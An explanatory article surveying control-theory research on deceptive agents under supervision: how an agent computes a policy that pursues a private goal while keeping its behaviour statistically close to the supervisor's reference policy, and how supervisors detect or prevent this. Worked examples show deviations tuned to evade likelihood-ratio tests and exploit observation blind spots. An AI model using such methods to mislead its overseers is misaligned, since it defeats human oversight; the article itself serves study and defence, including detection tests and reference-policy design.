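# Deceptive policies in supervisory control: how they are computed, detected and prevented

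## What does it mean for an agent to deceive its supervisor?

Deception in supervisory control is a problem in control theory in which an autonomous agent misleads a supervisor who gives it instructions and observes the results. The agent has its own task, so it follows different instructions, chosen so that the results still look like those of an obedient agent. It misleads through its actions alone, without sending false messages. The deception succeeds when a supervisor who expected obedience has no good statistical grounds to doubt that the agent obeyed.

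*Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone on a surveillance contract. The client wants the drone to fly fast so that it surveys an area more efficiently. The operator would rather use a slower, battery-saving mode that makes the drone last longer. If the drone always flew slowly, the client would notice and might end the contract, so the operator has to save energy while keeping the flights close to what the client expects.

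*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019), presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, covers the general problem. It expresses the agent's and supervisor's tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. The journal article by the same researchers, *Deception in Supervisory Control* (2021), uses the simpler task of reaching certain states. It adds the proofs, a result on how hard the supervisor's side of the problem is, methods for tackling it, and another numerical example.

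### The supervisor, the agent and the environment

Karabag and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For the drone, a state might be a position and a battery level, an action might be a throttle setting, and the transition probabilities would account for wind. The agent and its supervisor both know the full MDP.

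A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It may depend on everything that has happened so far; a policy that depends only on the current state is stationary. The supervisor issues a reference policy and expects the agent to complete the supervisor's task by following it, but the agent may follow a deceptive policy instead. A path is a sequence of states that the agent passes through. Either policy, combined with the transition probabilities, determines the probability of each possible path, and these probabilities make up the policy's path distribution.

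The supervisor sees the transitions between states but not the actions. A client who watches the drone drift off its route cannot tell directly whether the pilot steered it there or the wind did. Two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities look identical to the supervisor, so an agent can swap one for the other without risk of detection. The agent can also hide a deviation behind randomness, either in the environment or in the reference policy it was told to follow. Patil and colleagues point out that when every action has a certain outcome, the agent can deviate safely only if the reference policy itself picks actions at random. Otherwise any deviation has some probability of producing a path that an obedient agent could never have produced, and the supervisor would then be sure that the agent had deviated.

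The agent's reachability task is to arrive in one of a given set of target states with at least a given probability, ν. If the reference policy already achieves this, the agent has no reason to deviate. Otherwise, it looks among the policies that reach the target with probability at least ν for the one whose path distribution is closest to that of the reference policy. This policy can be found by solving a convex program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The supervisor's problem is to choose a reference policy that leaves the agent no such close alternative.

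"Deception" has a narrower meaning here than in some related research. The agent stays as close as it can to what the supervisor already expects, so that it can plausibly deny whatever it brings about. Karabag and colleagues contrast this with work in which an agent exploits an adversary's mistaken beliefs by doing something unexpected, and with work in which the agent behaves in ways that let the adversary infer little. Their approach requires the supervisor to have definite expectations, because without a reference policy and a known environment there would be no probabilities for the agent to stay close to.

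### How closeness is measured

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write A(ξ) for the probability of path ξ under the agent's policy and R(ξ) for its probability under the reference policy. Then

KL(A ‖ R) = Σ A(ξ) log [A(ξ) / R(ξ)],

where the sum runs over all paths and the logarithm is the natural one, so that the unit is the nat. Each term compares how well the two policies explain one path, and the weights A(ξ) reflect how often the agent actually produces it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide. It is infinite if the agent ever produces a path that the reference policy rules out, since a single such path is proof of deviation.

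The order of the two distributions matters because KL(A ‖ R) and KL(R ‖ A) generally differ. KL(A ‖ R) is the relevant one for the agent, since it averages over what the supervisor will see if the agent deviates. In information theory, it is the extra information needed to encode the agent's paths with a code designed for the reference policy. Karabag and colleagues interpret it as a measure of plausibility, because when it is small, the reference policy explains the agent's behaviour nearly as well as the true policy does.

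KL divergence also satisfies the data processing inequality. For any summary the supervisor computes from the paths, such as an average speed or a count of arrivals, the divergence between the two distributions of that summary cannot exceed the divergence between the two path distributions. An agent that keeps the divergence over whole paths small therefore keeps it small for every such statistic, and doesn't need to guess which one the supervisor will look at.

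### The likelihood-ratio test

A second reason for the choice comes from the theory of statistical tests. Karabag, in *Deceptive Planning for Supervised Autonomous Agents*, a seminar abstract, describes deception itself as a hypothesis-testing problem. The supervisor has watched n paths and must decide between two hypotheses, that the agent followed the reference policy and that it followed the deceptive one. The likelihood-ratio test computes

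L = log Pr(paths | deceptive policy) − log Pr(paths | reference policy)

and flags a deviation when L reaches some constant c. A high c protects honest agents from false alarms, and a low c lets fewer deceptive ones through. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm probability misses fewer deceivers.

If the paths are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so L is a sum of n terms of the form log [A(ξ) / R(ξ)]. When the agent is using the deceptive policy, the expected value of each term is KL(A ‖ R), by the definition above, so the expected value of L is n × KL(A ‖ R). A policy that minimizes the divergence therefore minimizes the expected evidence against the agent for any number of paths.

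The test requires the supervisor to know the deceptive policy, which a real supervisor seldom would. This assumption is pessimistic for the agent, which strengthens the results from the agent's point of view, because a supervisor who has to guess at the deceptive policy can do no better. A more serious problem is that Karabag and colleagues conclude that the policy with the smallest divergence is, in expectation, the least likely to be detected. One policy can have a lower average L than another and still have a higher probability that L exceeds c. Patil and colleagues are more careful and treat the divergence as a proxy for the detection rate.

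### What could have happened by chance

Karabag and colleagues also support this measure with Sanov's theorem, a result about how often random samples look untypical. Suppose an agent follows the reference policy exactly and produces n paths. The policy reaches the target states with probability less than ν, but by chance a share of ν or more of the paths might end there. For large n, the probability of this is roughly exp(−n × KL*), where KL* is the smallest divergence the deceptive agent can achieve. If it does happen, the paths will most probably be distributed as they would be under the optimal deceptive policy.

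The agent imitates the most probable way its goal could have come about by accident. The supervisor cannot rule the accident out, and any other behavior that reached the target states equally often would be less plausible as an accident. However, the probability of such an accident shrinks exponentially as the supervisor observes more paths.

### A limit on every test

The arguments so far concern averages and approximations. Patil and colleagues, whose article extends the problem to continuous states and simulation-based control, add an exact bound that holds for any test the supervisor might use. It is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. They state it for a single observed path, and for n independent paths it becomes

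false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ ½ exp(−n × KL(A ‖ R)).

A false alarm occurs when the supervisor accuses an honest agent, and a miss occurs when the supervisor fails to detect a deceptive one. The error sum, which is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss, is 1 for a supervisor who ignores the evidence and tosses a coin, and 0 for a perfect test.

The derivation takes two steps. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. Whichever set of observations the supervisor treats as incriminating, the error sum equals 1 minus the difference between the two policies' probabilities of that set, so it cannot fall below 1 − TV. The second step links TV to the divergence. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, proves that TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)),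 and the right-hand side is never more than 1 − ½ exp(−KL). One of the proofs starts from the identity

1 − TV² = (sum of the larger of A and R) × (sum of the smaller of A and R),

where both sums run over all outcomes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this product is at least the square of Σ √(A × R), and Jensen's inequality shows that the square is at least exp(−KL). Because the divergences of independent observations add up, n paths simply put n × KL in place of KL.

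The better-known Pinsker inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), becomes uninformative once the divergence exceeds 2, as Canonne notes, because TV never exceeds 1. If the supervisor keeps watching, n × KL will eventually pass 2, but the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays informative however long the record becomes.

### A four-state example

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP of four states, s0 to s3. The agent starts in s0, the only state where it has a choice, and moves once to one of the other three. The reference policy prescribes the action beta, which leads to s1, s2 and s3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The agent's goal is to reach s3 with probability at least 0.2. Another action, gamma, leads to s3 with certainty.

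The blunt solution is to take gamma every time. The agent then always ends in s3, an outcome to which the reference policy gives probability 0.1, and the divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. That is far more deviation than the task requires. If the agent takes beta with probability b and gamma otherwise, it reaches s3 with probability 0.1b + (1 − b). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives b = 8/9, so the agent follows its instructions about 89 per cent of the time and takes gamma in the remaining 11 per cent. The divergence is now

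0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats,

which the article rounds to 0.04. The agent gets what it needs at about a fiftieth of the cost of always taking gamma.

No policy that deceives successfully can have a lower divergence than the mixture. Suppose the supervisor recorded only whether the agent ended in s3. An obedient agent does so with probability 0.1 and a successful deceiver with probability at least 0.2, so the divergence between these two distributions is at least 0.044. By the data processing inequality, the divergence over full paths cannot be lower. The mixture attains this minimum because, when the agent does not end in s3, it ends in the other two states in the ratio of 8 to 1, just as an obedient agent would. Sanov's theorem leads to the same result. If an obedient agent happened to reach s3 twice as often as expected, we would still expect the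 ratio between the other two states to be 8 to 1.

At 0.044 nats per path, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound implies that any test the supervisor uses has an error sum of at least ½ exp(−0.44), or 0.32, after 10 paths. After 100 paths, the bound falls to ½ exp(−4.4), or 0.006. These figures are calculated from the example and do not come from either article.

A low bound does not guarantee that the supervisor will succeed, since the true error may lie well above it. This example is small enough that we can compute the true error. Each path that ends in s3 adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to L, and any other path subtracts 0.12, so the likelihood-ratio test depends only on how many paths end in s3. The error sum is smallest at c = 0, where the supervisor flags the agent if at least 2 of 10 paths, or 15 of 100, end in s3.

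| Paths observed | Lower bound on the error sum | Error sum of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

The supervisor learns almost nothing from one path. After 100 paths, the best test still misclassifies about 7 per cent of honest agents and 8 per cent of deceptive ones, which is much worse than the bound of 0.006 might suggest. By 500 paths, the two error rates sum to less than 0.01. An agent that always took gamma would be detected much sooner. Three paths would be almost enough, because an obedient agent ends in s3 three times in a row with probability only 0.001.

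The small deviation eventually becomes detectable because the average difference in L grows in proportion to the number of paths, while the random scatter of L grows only with the square root of that number. L rises by an average of 0.044 per path under the mixture and falls by an average of 0.037 under the reference policy. After 10 paths, the two averages are 0.8 apart, but the scatter (one standard deviation) is about 1.0 under the mixture, so the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. After 100 paths, the averages are 8.1 apart and the scatter is only 3.2. Any fixed divergence above zero can eventually be detected this way, provided that the agent keeps to the same policy, the paths are independent and the supervisor knows what to look for.

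The agent can delay detection by settling for a smaller increase in its chance of reaching its goal. In a textbook case that Canonne works through, the number of tosses needed to tell a fair coin from one whose probability of heads is off by ε grows as 1/ε². The four-state example is similar. An agent that settled for reaching s3 with probability 0.15, half the increase over the obedient rate, would produce a divergence of about 0.012 nats, and its supervisor would need three to four times as many paths to accumulate the same expected evidence.

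## How can a supervisor detect deception or make it detectable?

Karabag and colleagues ran simulations in two environments to test how hard it is to detect the policy with the smallest divergence. One is a randomly generated MDP with 21 states. An obedient agent has a 0.15 probability of stopping at each step, so its paths last about seven steps on average. The agent's task is to visit one particular state before it stops, and an agent following the reference policy does this with probability 0.30.

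The other environment is a road network in the north-east of San Francisco, where each intersection is a state and each road is an action. The reference policy represents an average driver and comes from traffic densities on Google Maps. The agent's goal is to patrol the intersection with the most crimes while driving like an average driver, who passes that intersection with probability 0.28. The same mathematics applies even though the deception here is benign.

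For each environment, the researchers computed three policies that raise the probability of success to 0.9. The first minimizes the KL divergence. The second minimizes the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the agent's occupation measures and those of the reference policy, and the third minimizes the L2 distance (the straight-line distance) between them. An occupation measure is the expected number of times a policy takes a given action in a given state.

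Each policy went through 100 simulations of 100 independent paths. For every simulation, the researchers plotted the log-probability of the paths under the reference policy and the log-likelihood ratio L. For comparison they also simulated a lucky accident, in which an obedient agent happens to succeed 90 per cent of the time. They did this by mixing successful and unsuccessful reference paths in the ratio of nine to one. (The article's formula draws both kinds from the unsuccessful paths, which is evidently a misprint.)

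The L1 and L2 policies produced paths that were more probable under the reference policy than the KL policy's paths were, but they also had higher likelihood ratios. A likelihood-ratio test would therefore catch them more easily than the KL policy's paths, which looked most like lucky accidents.

### Why more probable paths can be more incriminating

The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the paths are under the agent's own policy. If we average over the agent's paths, the definition of the divergence splits into two parts:

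KL(A ‖ R) = average of log A(ξ) − average of log R(ξ).

An agent can raise the second average by more often choosing the paths that are most likely under the reference policy. But this also concentrates the agent's own distribution, which raises the first average, so the divergence can grow.

Suppose an obedient agent reaches the target by a common route with probability 0.2 and by a rare route with probability 0.1, and otherwise misses it. A deceptive agent that needs to reach the target with probability 0.9 could raise only the common route's probability, to 0.8, or raise both probabilities in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.3.

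| Policy | Common route | Rare route | Miss | Average log R | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Extra success on the common route | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.55 | 0.91 |
| Extra success in proportion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.69 | 0.79 |

Both deceptive policies are at an L1 distance of 1.2 from the reference policy, and no successful policy is closer. The one that favours the common route produces more probable paths but is easier to catch. An obedient agent that succeeded 90 times out of 100 by luck would have taken the rare route about 30 times, whereas an agent following this policy takes it only 10 times.

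The KL policy is therefore the hardest to detect with one particular test. In the made-up case, a supervisor who looked only at the log-probability under the reference policy would find the proportional policy slightly more suspicious than the KL policy, because its average of −1.69 is further from the obedient policy's −0.80.

The simulations are also weaker evidence than they might appear, because the KL policy minimizes the expected value of L by construction and so was bound to have the lowest average. They show only that this advantage is visible in samples of 100 paths. Karabag and colleagues did not set a threshold for the test or report how often it detected each policy.

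### The least detectable patrol is still easy to detect

Suppose the supervisor in San Francisco ignores the driver's route and records only whether each trip passed the intersection. The two success probabilities then give a divergence of

0.9 × log(0.9/0.28) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.72) ≈ 0.85 nats per path.

The data processing inequality implies that the divergence over whole paths is at least this large for any policy that achieves the agent's task. The same calculation for the random MDP gives 0.79 nats. Neither figure appears in the article.

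After 100 trips, a supervisor who knows the agent's policy can therefore expect at least 85 nats of evidence. An honest driver would pass the intersection on about 28 trips, while the patrol would pass it on about 90. The probability that an honest driver passes it 90 times or more is below exp(−85), or roughly 1 in 10³⁷. The patrol's record is too improbable to be believed as a lucky accident, even though it looks like one.

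Even ten trips are nearly enough to tell patrols from honest drivers. If the supervisor flags any driver who passes the intersection on at least 7 of the 10 trips, they will wrongly flag 0.7 per cent of honest drivers and miss 1.3 per cent of patrols. The supervisor doesn't need to know the agent's policy, only which intersection to watch.

### When the supervisor does not know what to look for

A supervisor with no idea of the agent's goal has a harder job. Suppose the agent follows A but the supervisor tests for another deviation, B. The average evidence per path is then

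KL(A ‖ R) − KL(A ‖ B).

The wrong guess reduces the evidence against the agent by an average of KL(A ‖ B) per path. If B is further from the agent's behaviour than the reference policy is, the evidence will favour the reference policy on average. In the four-state example, a supervisor might suspect the agent of always taking gamma, when it does so only 11 per cent of the time. Once a path ends anywhere but s3, the observed paths have probability zero under the supervisor's hypothesis, and the test will never flag the agent.

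A supervisor who doesn't know which deviation to look for can test for many at once. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops tests for an observer who sees each agent's actions. After every action, the observer computes a likelihood ratio, which is the action's probability under a hypothesized deviation divided by its probability under the prescribed policy, and uses it to update the running evidence. The expected time to detection depends on how distinguishable the two policies are. To cover many deviations, the method averages their likelihood ratios, weighting each plausible deviation by a prior.

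The same averaging works for whole paths. If the true deviation has weight w, the averaged ratio is at least w times the ratio computed by a supervisor who knew the true deviation. Averaging therefore loses at most log(1/w) nats of evidence in total, however long the record becomes. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the loss is at most 6.9 nats. Making up for it would take about eight more trips in the San Francisco example, but more than 150 more paths in the four-state example, where each path provides only 0.044 nats of evidence against the deceptive agent.

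False alarms remain rare even if the list of candidates is poor. When the agent is honest, the expected value of the averaged ratio is 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the ratio has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. The supervisor can therefore check the ratio after every path and stop as soon as it reaches 100. However, the bound on lost evidence holds only if the true deviation is on the list, so an agent with an unforeseen goal may never trigger the alarm.

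### Choosing instructions that expose deviation

The supervisor can also act before the agent starts, by choosing a reference policy that is hard to imitate. Karabag and colleagues formulate this choice as a maximin problem:

maximize over R the minimum over A of KL(A ‖ R),

where the agent must reach its target with probability at least ν, and an obedient agent must complete each of the supervisor's tasks with at least a required probability. The inner minimum is the agent's convex program. The supervisor chooses R first, assuming that the agent will reply with the least detectable policy that achieves its goal. To do this, the supervisor must know the agent's target and its value of ν.

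In the four-state MDP, suppose the supervisor needs the agent to reach s1 or s2 with probability at least 0.9, and the agent wants to reach s3 with probability at least 0.1. If the reference policy prescribes action beta, the agent reaches s3 often enough by obeying, so the divergence is zero. The supervisor can instead prescribe a third action, alpha, which never leads to s3. A single arrival in s3 then proves that the agent deviated, and the divergence is infinite.

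Most environments have no such clean solution. When the supervisor cannot rule out the agent's target altogether, it has to choose a reference policy that trades off the probabilities of many paths, which makes the supervisor's problem much harder than the agent's.

### Why the best reference policy is hard to find

Another one-move example from Karabag and colleagues shows the difficulty. The agent starts in state s and ends in q1, q2 or q3. The actions have the same names as before but different outcomes.

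| Action | Probability of q1 | Probability of q2 | Probability of q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| beta | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| gamma | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent must end in q1 or q2 with certainty, so it has to take gamma whatever the supervisor prescribes. The supervisor's only goal is to maximize the divergence. Prescribing alpha gives 1.30 nats and prescribing beta gives 1.22, but an even mixture of the two gives only 1.20. A supervisor who starts at beta and tries only small changes will find that each one lowers the divergence, and so will never discover that alpha is better.

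In a convex program, every local optimum is global, so this cannot happen. Karabag and colleagues argue that changing variables would not help, because the two peaks remain if the new variables describe the same stationary policies through a continuous one-to-one mapping. This argument covers only changes of variables, so another fast method might still exist.

The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance of it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof starts from the set partition problem, which is also NP-hard. In that problem, we are given a table of zeros and ones and must decide whether we can select some of the columns so that every row has exactly one 1 among them.

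The next step is a 1996 result by Matsui on linear multiplicative programming, the task of minimizing the product of two linear expressions under linear constraints. Matsui showed how to turn any set partition table into such a problem, with variables that may take fractional values. He chose the coefficients so that the product can fall to a certain threshold only if the table has a valid selection of columns. A fast method for solving these programs would therefore also solve set partition quickly.

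Karabag and colleagues then turn Matsui's program into a supervisor's problem. They construct an MDP in which the agent makes one move and must reach a state w1 with probability at least ½. Only one action achieves this, and it leads to w1 and another state, w2, with probability ½ each. If an obedient agent reaches these states with probabilities k1 and k2, the divergence is

½ log(1/(2 × k1)) + ½ log(1/(2 × k2)) = −½ log(4 × k1 × k2).

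To maximize the divergence, the supervisor has to minimize the product k1 × k2. Both probabilities are linear in the reference policy's action probabilities, and the supervisor's tasks supply the linear constraints, so this is Matsui's problem again. The MDP and the list of tasks grow only polynomially with the size of the table. (A sketch in the article's main text gives the reductions in the reverse order, but the full proof in the supplement has them the right way round.)

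The agent's reply is forced in this construction and the path is one step long, so the hardness doesn't come from anticipating a subtle opponent or planning far ahead. But the construction uses many supervisor tasks, and more as the table grows, so it leaves open whether the problem is hard for a supervisor with only one task.

Finding a reference policy that completes the supervisor's tasks is much easier than finding one that also maximizes the divergence. The easier problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and tasks when the target states are absorbing (the agent never leaves them).

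### Two practical methods

Karabag and colleagues propose using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large optimization problem into smaller ones. The divergence is a sum of contributions from individual states, so the method first solves a small maximin problem for each state. These solutions generally don't fit together into a possible pattern of movement, so the method then adjusts them to the nearest occupation measures that describe possible movement and satisfy the task constraints. It then updates penalties for the remaining disagreement and repeats the cycle.

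Each small problem has only as many variables as the state has actions, up to a constant factor. But the small problems are nonconvex, and the researchers know of no guarantee that the procedure converges.

Their alternative uses a linear program to find the reference policy that completes the supervisor's tasks while minimizing r, the probability that an obedient agent reaches the deceptive agent's target. When r is less than ν, applying the data processing inequality only to whether a path reaches the target gives a lower bound on the divergence, and this bound rises as r falls. If r can be zero, the resulting policy is optimal because the divergence is infinite.

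ADMM and a linear program were compared on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in another direction. The supervisor wants it to reach a green square, which happens eventually under any policy, and the agent wants to visit a red square with probability at least 0.3. ADMM came close to its limiting value of 0.150 nats after a few tens of iterations, and its reference policy gradually moved away from the red squares. The linear program also gave 0.150 nats.

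During the ADMM run, the reference policy's divergence from the method's current deceptive policy sometimes jumped while its divergence from the best possible deceptive policy fell. The reference policy had adapted to a weak deceptive policy, which left it more vulnerable to a strong one. A supervisor who uses the method should therefore evaluate each reference policy against the agent's best response, which the convex program computes.

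The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that 0.150 is the maximum, since each method only shows that the supervisor can do at least that well. A divergence of 0.150 nats per path is also modest evidence. By the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, the sum of any test's two error rates is still at least 0.11 after ten paths. By the data processing bound, this divergence is possible only if an obedient agent visits a red square in at least 10 per cent of runs. No reference policy on this grid can make those visits rarer than the linear program does, so a deceptive agent can always blame some of its visits on slipping.

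### Visible deviations or rare harm

The linear program can also select the wrong policy. In the example with q1, q2 and q3, an obedient agent reaches the agent's target with probability 0.40 under alpha and 0.30 under beta. The linear program therefore selects beta, although alpha gives the higher divergence.

We can split the divergence into the evidence from whether the agent reaches the target and the evidence from which of the two target states it reaches.

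| Reference policy | Honest probability of the target | Evidence from reaching it | Evidence from q1 or q2 | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| beta | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

The deceptive agent ends in q2 with probability 0.60. Under alpha, an obedient agent rarely ends there, so each visit is suspicious. Under beta, an obedient agent that reaches the target is equally likely to be in q1 or q2, which is close to the deceptive agent's 40/60 split. The linear program does not account for this difference because it treats all paths to the target alike.

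The loss can be much larger. Suppose alpha led to q2 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.08, and to q3 correspondingly more often. Alpha's divergence would rise to 3.93 nats. An obedient agent would still reach the target slightly more often under alpha (32 per cent of the time) than under beta (30 per cent), so the linear program would still select beta, whose divergence is 1.22 nats. Karabag and colleagues note that the gap has no upper limit.

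If reaching the target is harmful, though, the linear program's choice has an advantage. With the original numbers, alpha causes harm in 40 per cent of honest runs and beta in 30 per cent. A supervisor who waits for a likelihood ratio of 100, or 4.6 nats, would need about 3.5 paths under alpha and 3.8 under beta. Unless deception is very likely, that small difference does not justify one additional harmful outcome in every ten honest runs. With the altered numbers, however, the supervisor would need little more than one path under alpha, which would cause only two additional harmful outcomes per hundred honest runs.

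The maximin problem has no term for harm done by an obedient agent, so a supervisor who wants to limit that harm has to add a constraint. For example, the supervisor could require an obedient agent to end in q3 with probability at least 0.70. Only beta satisfies this. Choosing beta gives the supervisor 0.07 nats less evidence per path with the original numbers, and 2.7 nats less with the altered ones.

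## What changes when the supervisor sees less or the model is different?

The methods described so far assume that the supervisor sees every state the agent passes through. Many supervisors see less. A camera may cover only one room, and a log may omit some events. *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2023) keeps the MDP and the reference policy, but the supervisor must decide from partial observations whether the agent obeyed.

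A supervisor who sees less still decides by a hypothesis test, but the test compares how likely the observations are under each policy. By the data processing inequality, a blind spot never hurts the agent, but how much it helps depends on where it is.

The four-state example illustrates the difference. An obedient agent ends in s1, s2 and s3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the deceptive agent's goal is to reach s3. The table gives the evidence per path, in nats, against two deceptive policies. These figures do not come from the article.

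| What the supervisor can see | Gamma 11 per cent of the time | Gamma every time |
|---|---|---|
| The exact final state | 0.044 | 2.30 |
| Only whether it is s3 | 0.044 | 2.30 |
| Only whether it is s1 | 0.0007 | 0.105 |

A supervisor with a sensor on s3 loses no evidence of deception, because neither policy changes the ratio between s1 and s2 in a way that would reveal the agent. With a sensor on s1 instead, the supervisor loses nearly all the evidence. An agent that took gamma every time could be detected only by its absence from s1, and an honest agent has a 1 per cent chance of avoiding s1 for 44 paths in a row. The supervisor would therefore need 44 paths to reach the confidence that two paths would give with a sensor on s3.

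A supervisor with only one sensor should use it to detect the outcome they want to prevent. If the sensor records every arrival at the agent's target, the lower bound from the two success rates holds for every deceptive policy, however little else the supervisor sees.

### Blind spots make the agent's problem harder

When the supervisor has full observation, the agent can find its best policy by solving a convex program. Karabag and colleagues prove that the agent's problem is NP-hard when the supervisor has only partial observation. The supervisor's problem of choosing a reference policy is NP-hard even with full observation.

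The problem is harder when the supervisor sees only an ambiguous signal, roughly because how suspicious the next signal looks depends on all the earlier ones, and the number of possible records of signals grows exponentially with their length. When the supervisor sees every state, the divergence is a sum of contributions from individual states.

As an approximation, Karabag and colleagues restrict the agent to mixture policies. This usually means that the agent picks one of several policies at random before it starts and then keeps to it. The probability of any record is then a weighted average of its probabilities under the separate policies. The divergence is a convex function of the weights, and they give an algorithm that converges to the best mixture.

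The best mixture may be easier to detect than the best policy overall, so a supervisor who relies on the mixture's divergence can overestimate how easy a clever agent would be to detect. The convex program for full observation does not have this problem.

NP-hardness doesn't protect the supervisor either, because it concerns the worst case. When every action has one outcome and every state produces one observation, a randomized algorithm finds a path for the agent in polynomial time and achieves the optimal value of the researchers' objective.

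### Continuous states

A finite list of states suits a road map better than a moving vehicle, whose position and speed vary continuously. Patil and colleagues handle continuous states, and they also replace the required success probability with a cost C for each path. The agent minimizes

average of C + λ × KL(A ‖ R),

where λ is the price the agent puts on one nat of divergence. A high λ makes for a cautious agent. This is a KL control problem, meaning a control problem in which deviating from some default behaviour has a cost measured by KL divergence.

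The supervisor here sees actions as well as states. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving a sum over time of the divergence between the two policies' choices of action.

In principle, the agent can solve the problem by working backwards from the last step. In each state, the best policy gives action u a probability proportional to

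R(u) × exp(−ρ(u) / λ),

where R(u) is its probability under the reference policy and ρ(u) is its immediate cost plus the expected cost from then on, including the price of later deviations. The agent starts from the supervisor's own probabilities and shifts them towards cheaper actions.

ρ is hard to compute in a continuous space because it depends on the value of every state the agent might enter next, and there are infinitely many. An exact solution is practical in special cases, such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs and a Gaussian reference policy. Otherwise, the computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

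### Sampling instead of solving

Patil and colleagues avoid this computation by assuming that every action has a certain outcome. The same reweighting then works for whole paths:

A(ξ) = R(ξ) × exp(−C(ξ) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−C/λ) over the paths of an obedient agent. The agent only needs a simulator. At each step, it simulates many obedient futures from its current state, picks one at random with weights exp(−C/λ), and takes the first action on that path. Then it starts again from the new state. This is a form of path integral control, a family of methods that compute control decisions from random simulations.

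The assumption matters because the agent cannot control chance events. If wind affected the vehicle, some simulated futures would score well only because of a lucky gust. Those futures would receive more weight, even though the agent could not make the gust happen.

As the number of simulations grows, the agent's choices converge to the optimal ones. Patil and colleagues leave open how many simulations a given accuracy requires. They note that the simulations can run in parallel, which lets the agent choose its actions while moving.

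The numerical example uses a simulated vehicle that moves like a unicycle. The supervisor wants it to reach a disc centred 45 units away within 50 time steps and to inspect the area on the way. The reference policy adds random variation to the acceleration and turning speed to encourage exploration. Parts of the area are under fire, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each time step there. The agent simulates 100,000 futures before each action.

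| Policy | Paths that avoid the fire | Evidence per path (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4% | 0 |
| Deceptive, λ = 3 | 48% | 0.87 to 2.48 |
| Deceptive, λ = 2 | 62% | 1.35 to 2.74 |
| Deceptive, λ = 0.5 | 94% | 2.80 to 3.16 |

The percentages come from the article, and the ranges in the last column follow from them if the simulations reach the exact optimum. The lower end of each range is the divergence that remains when the supervisor records only whether the vehicle avoided the fire. The upper end is the natural log of the factor by which the formula above raises the probability of each safe path. This factor is the same for all safe paths because they all have zero cost. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.94/0.04, or 23.5, so each safe path provides 3.16 nats of evidence, and no other path provides more.

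Two safe runs by the boldest agent would thus bring the likelihood ratio to about 550, well above the threshold of 100 used earlier. An honest vehicle so rarely comes through safely that a safe run is itself evidence of deception.

The article also plots the expected log-likelihood ratio on an axis that runs to 80, far above the upper limits in the table. The formula printed for the plot leaves out the logarithm, so even an obedient agent would score 1 per step instead of 0. If the plot follows this formula, its values aren't in nats, though its ranking of the three policies may still be correct.

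### Supervisors who look occasionally, and observers who learn

A supervisor who checks only now and then gathers evidence only at the checks. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that vehicles on water and in the air could pursue private goals while looking compliant when observed, which is a reason to make inspections hard to predict. In the grid-world simulations of *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), routes designed to fool a fixed observer worked much less well on one who learned the true destination after each run. Auditing finished runs therefore helps, although an agent that anticipates the observer's learning can go on deceiving.

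### Misleading an observer about a goal

In Cao and colleagues' work, the observer has not issued a policy and wants to know where the agent is going, not whether it is obeying.

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) develops a general framework for deceiving such an observer. Its central idea is a belief-induced reward, which depends on both what the agent does and what the observer believes. For example, a thief might gain more from standing next to a safe if the guard thinks the thief is a cleaner. The agent therefore plans over pairs of physical states and observer beliefs, and it may give up some physical progress to shift the observer's belief in its favor.

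To plan this way, the agent needs a model of how the adversary forms beliefs. In one common model, which Cao and colleagues describe, the observer assumes that agents tend to take efficient routes. For each candidate goal, the observer adds up how much the agent's actions so far fall short of the best actions for that goal. The probability of the goal is then proportional to

prior probability × exp(−total shortfall).

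Suppose the observer initially considers two destinations equally likely, and the agent's path so far is optimal for the decoy but falls short of optimal by 1 for the true goal. The observer then gives the true goal a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With a shortfall of 2, the probability drops to about 0.12.

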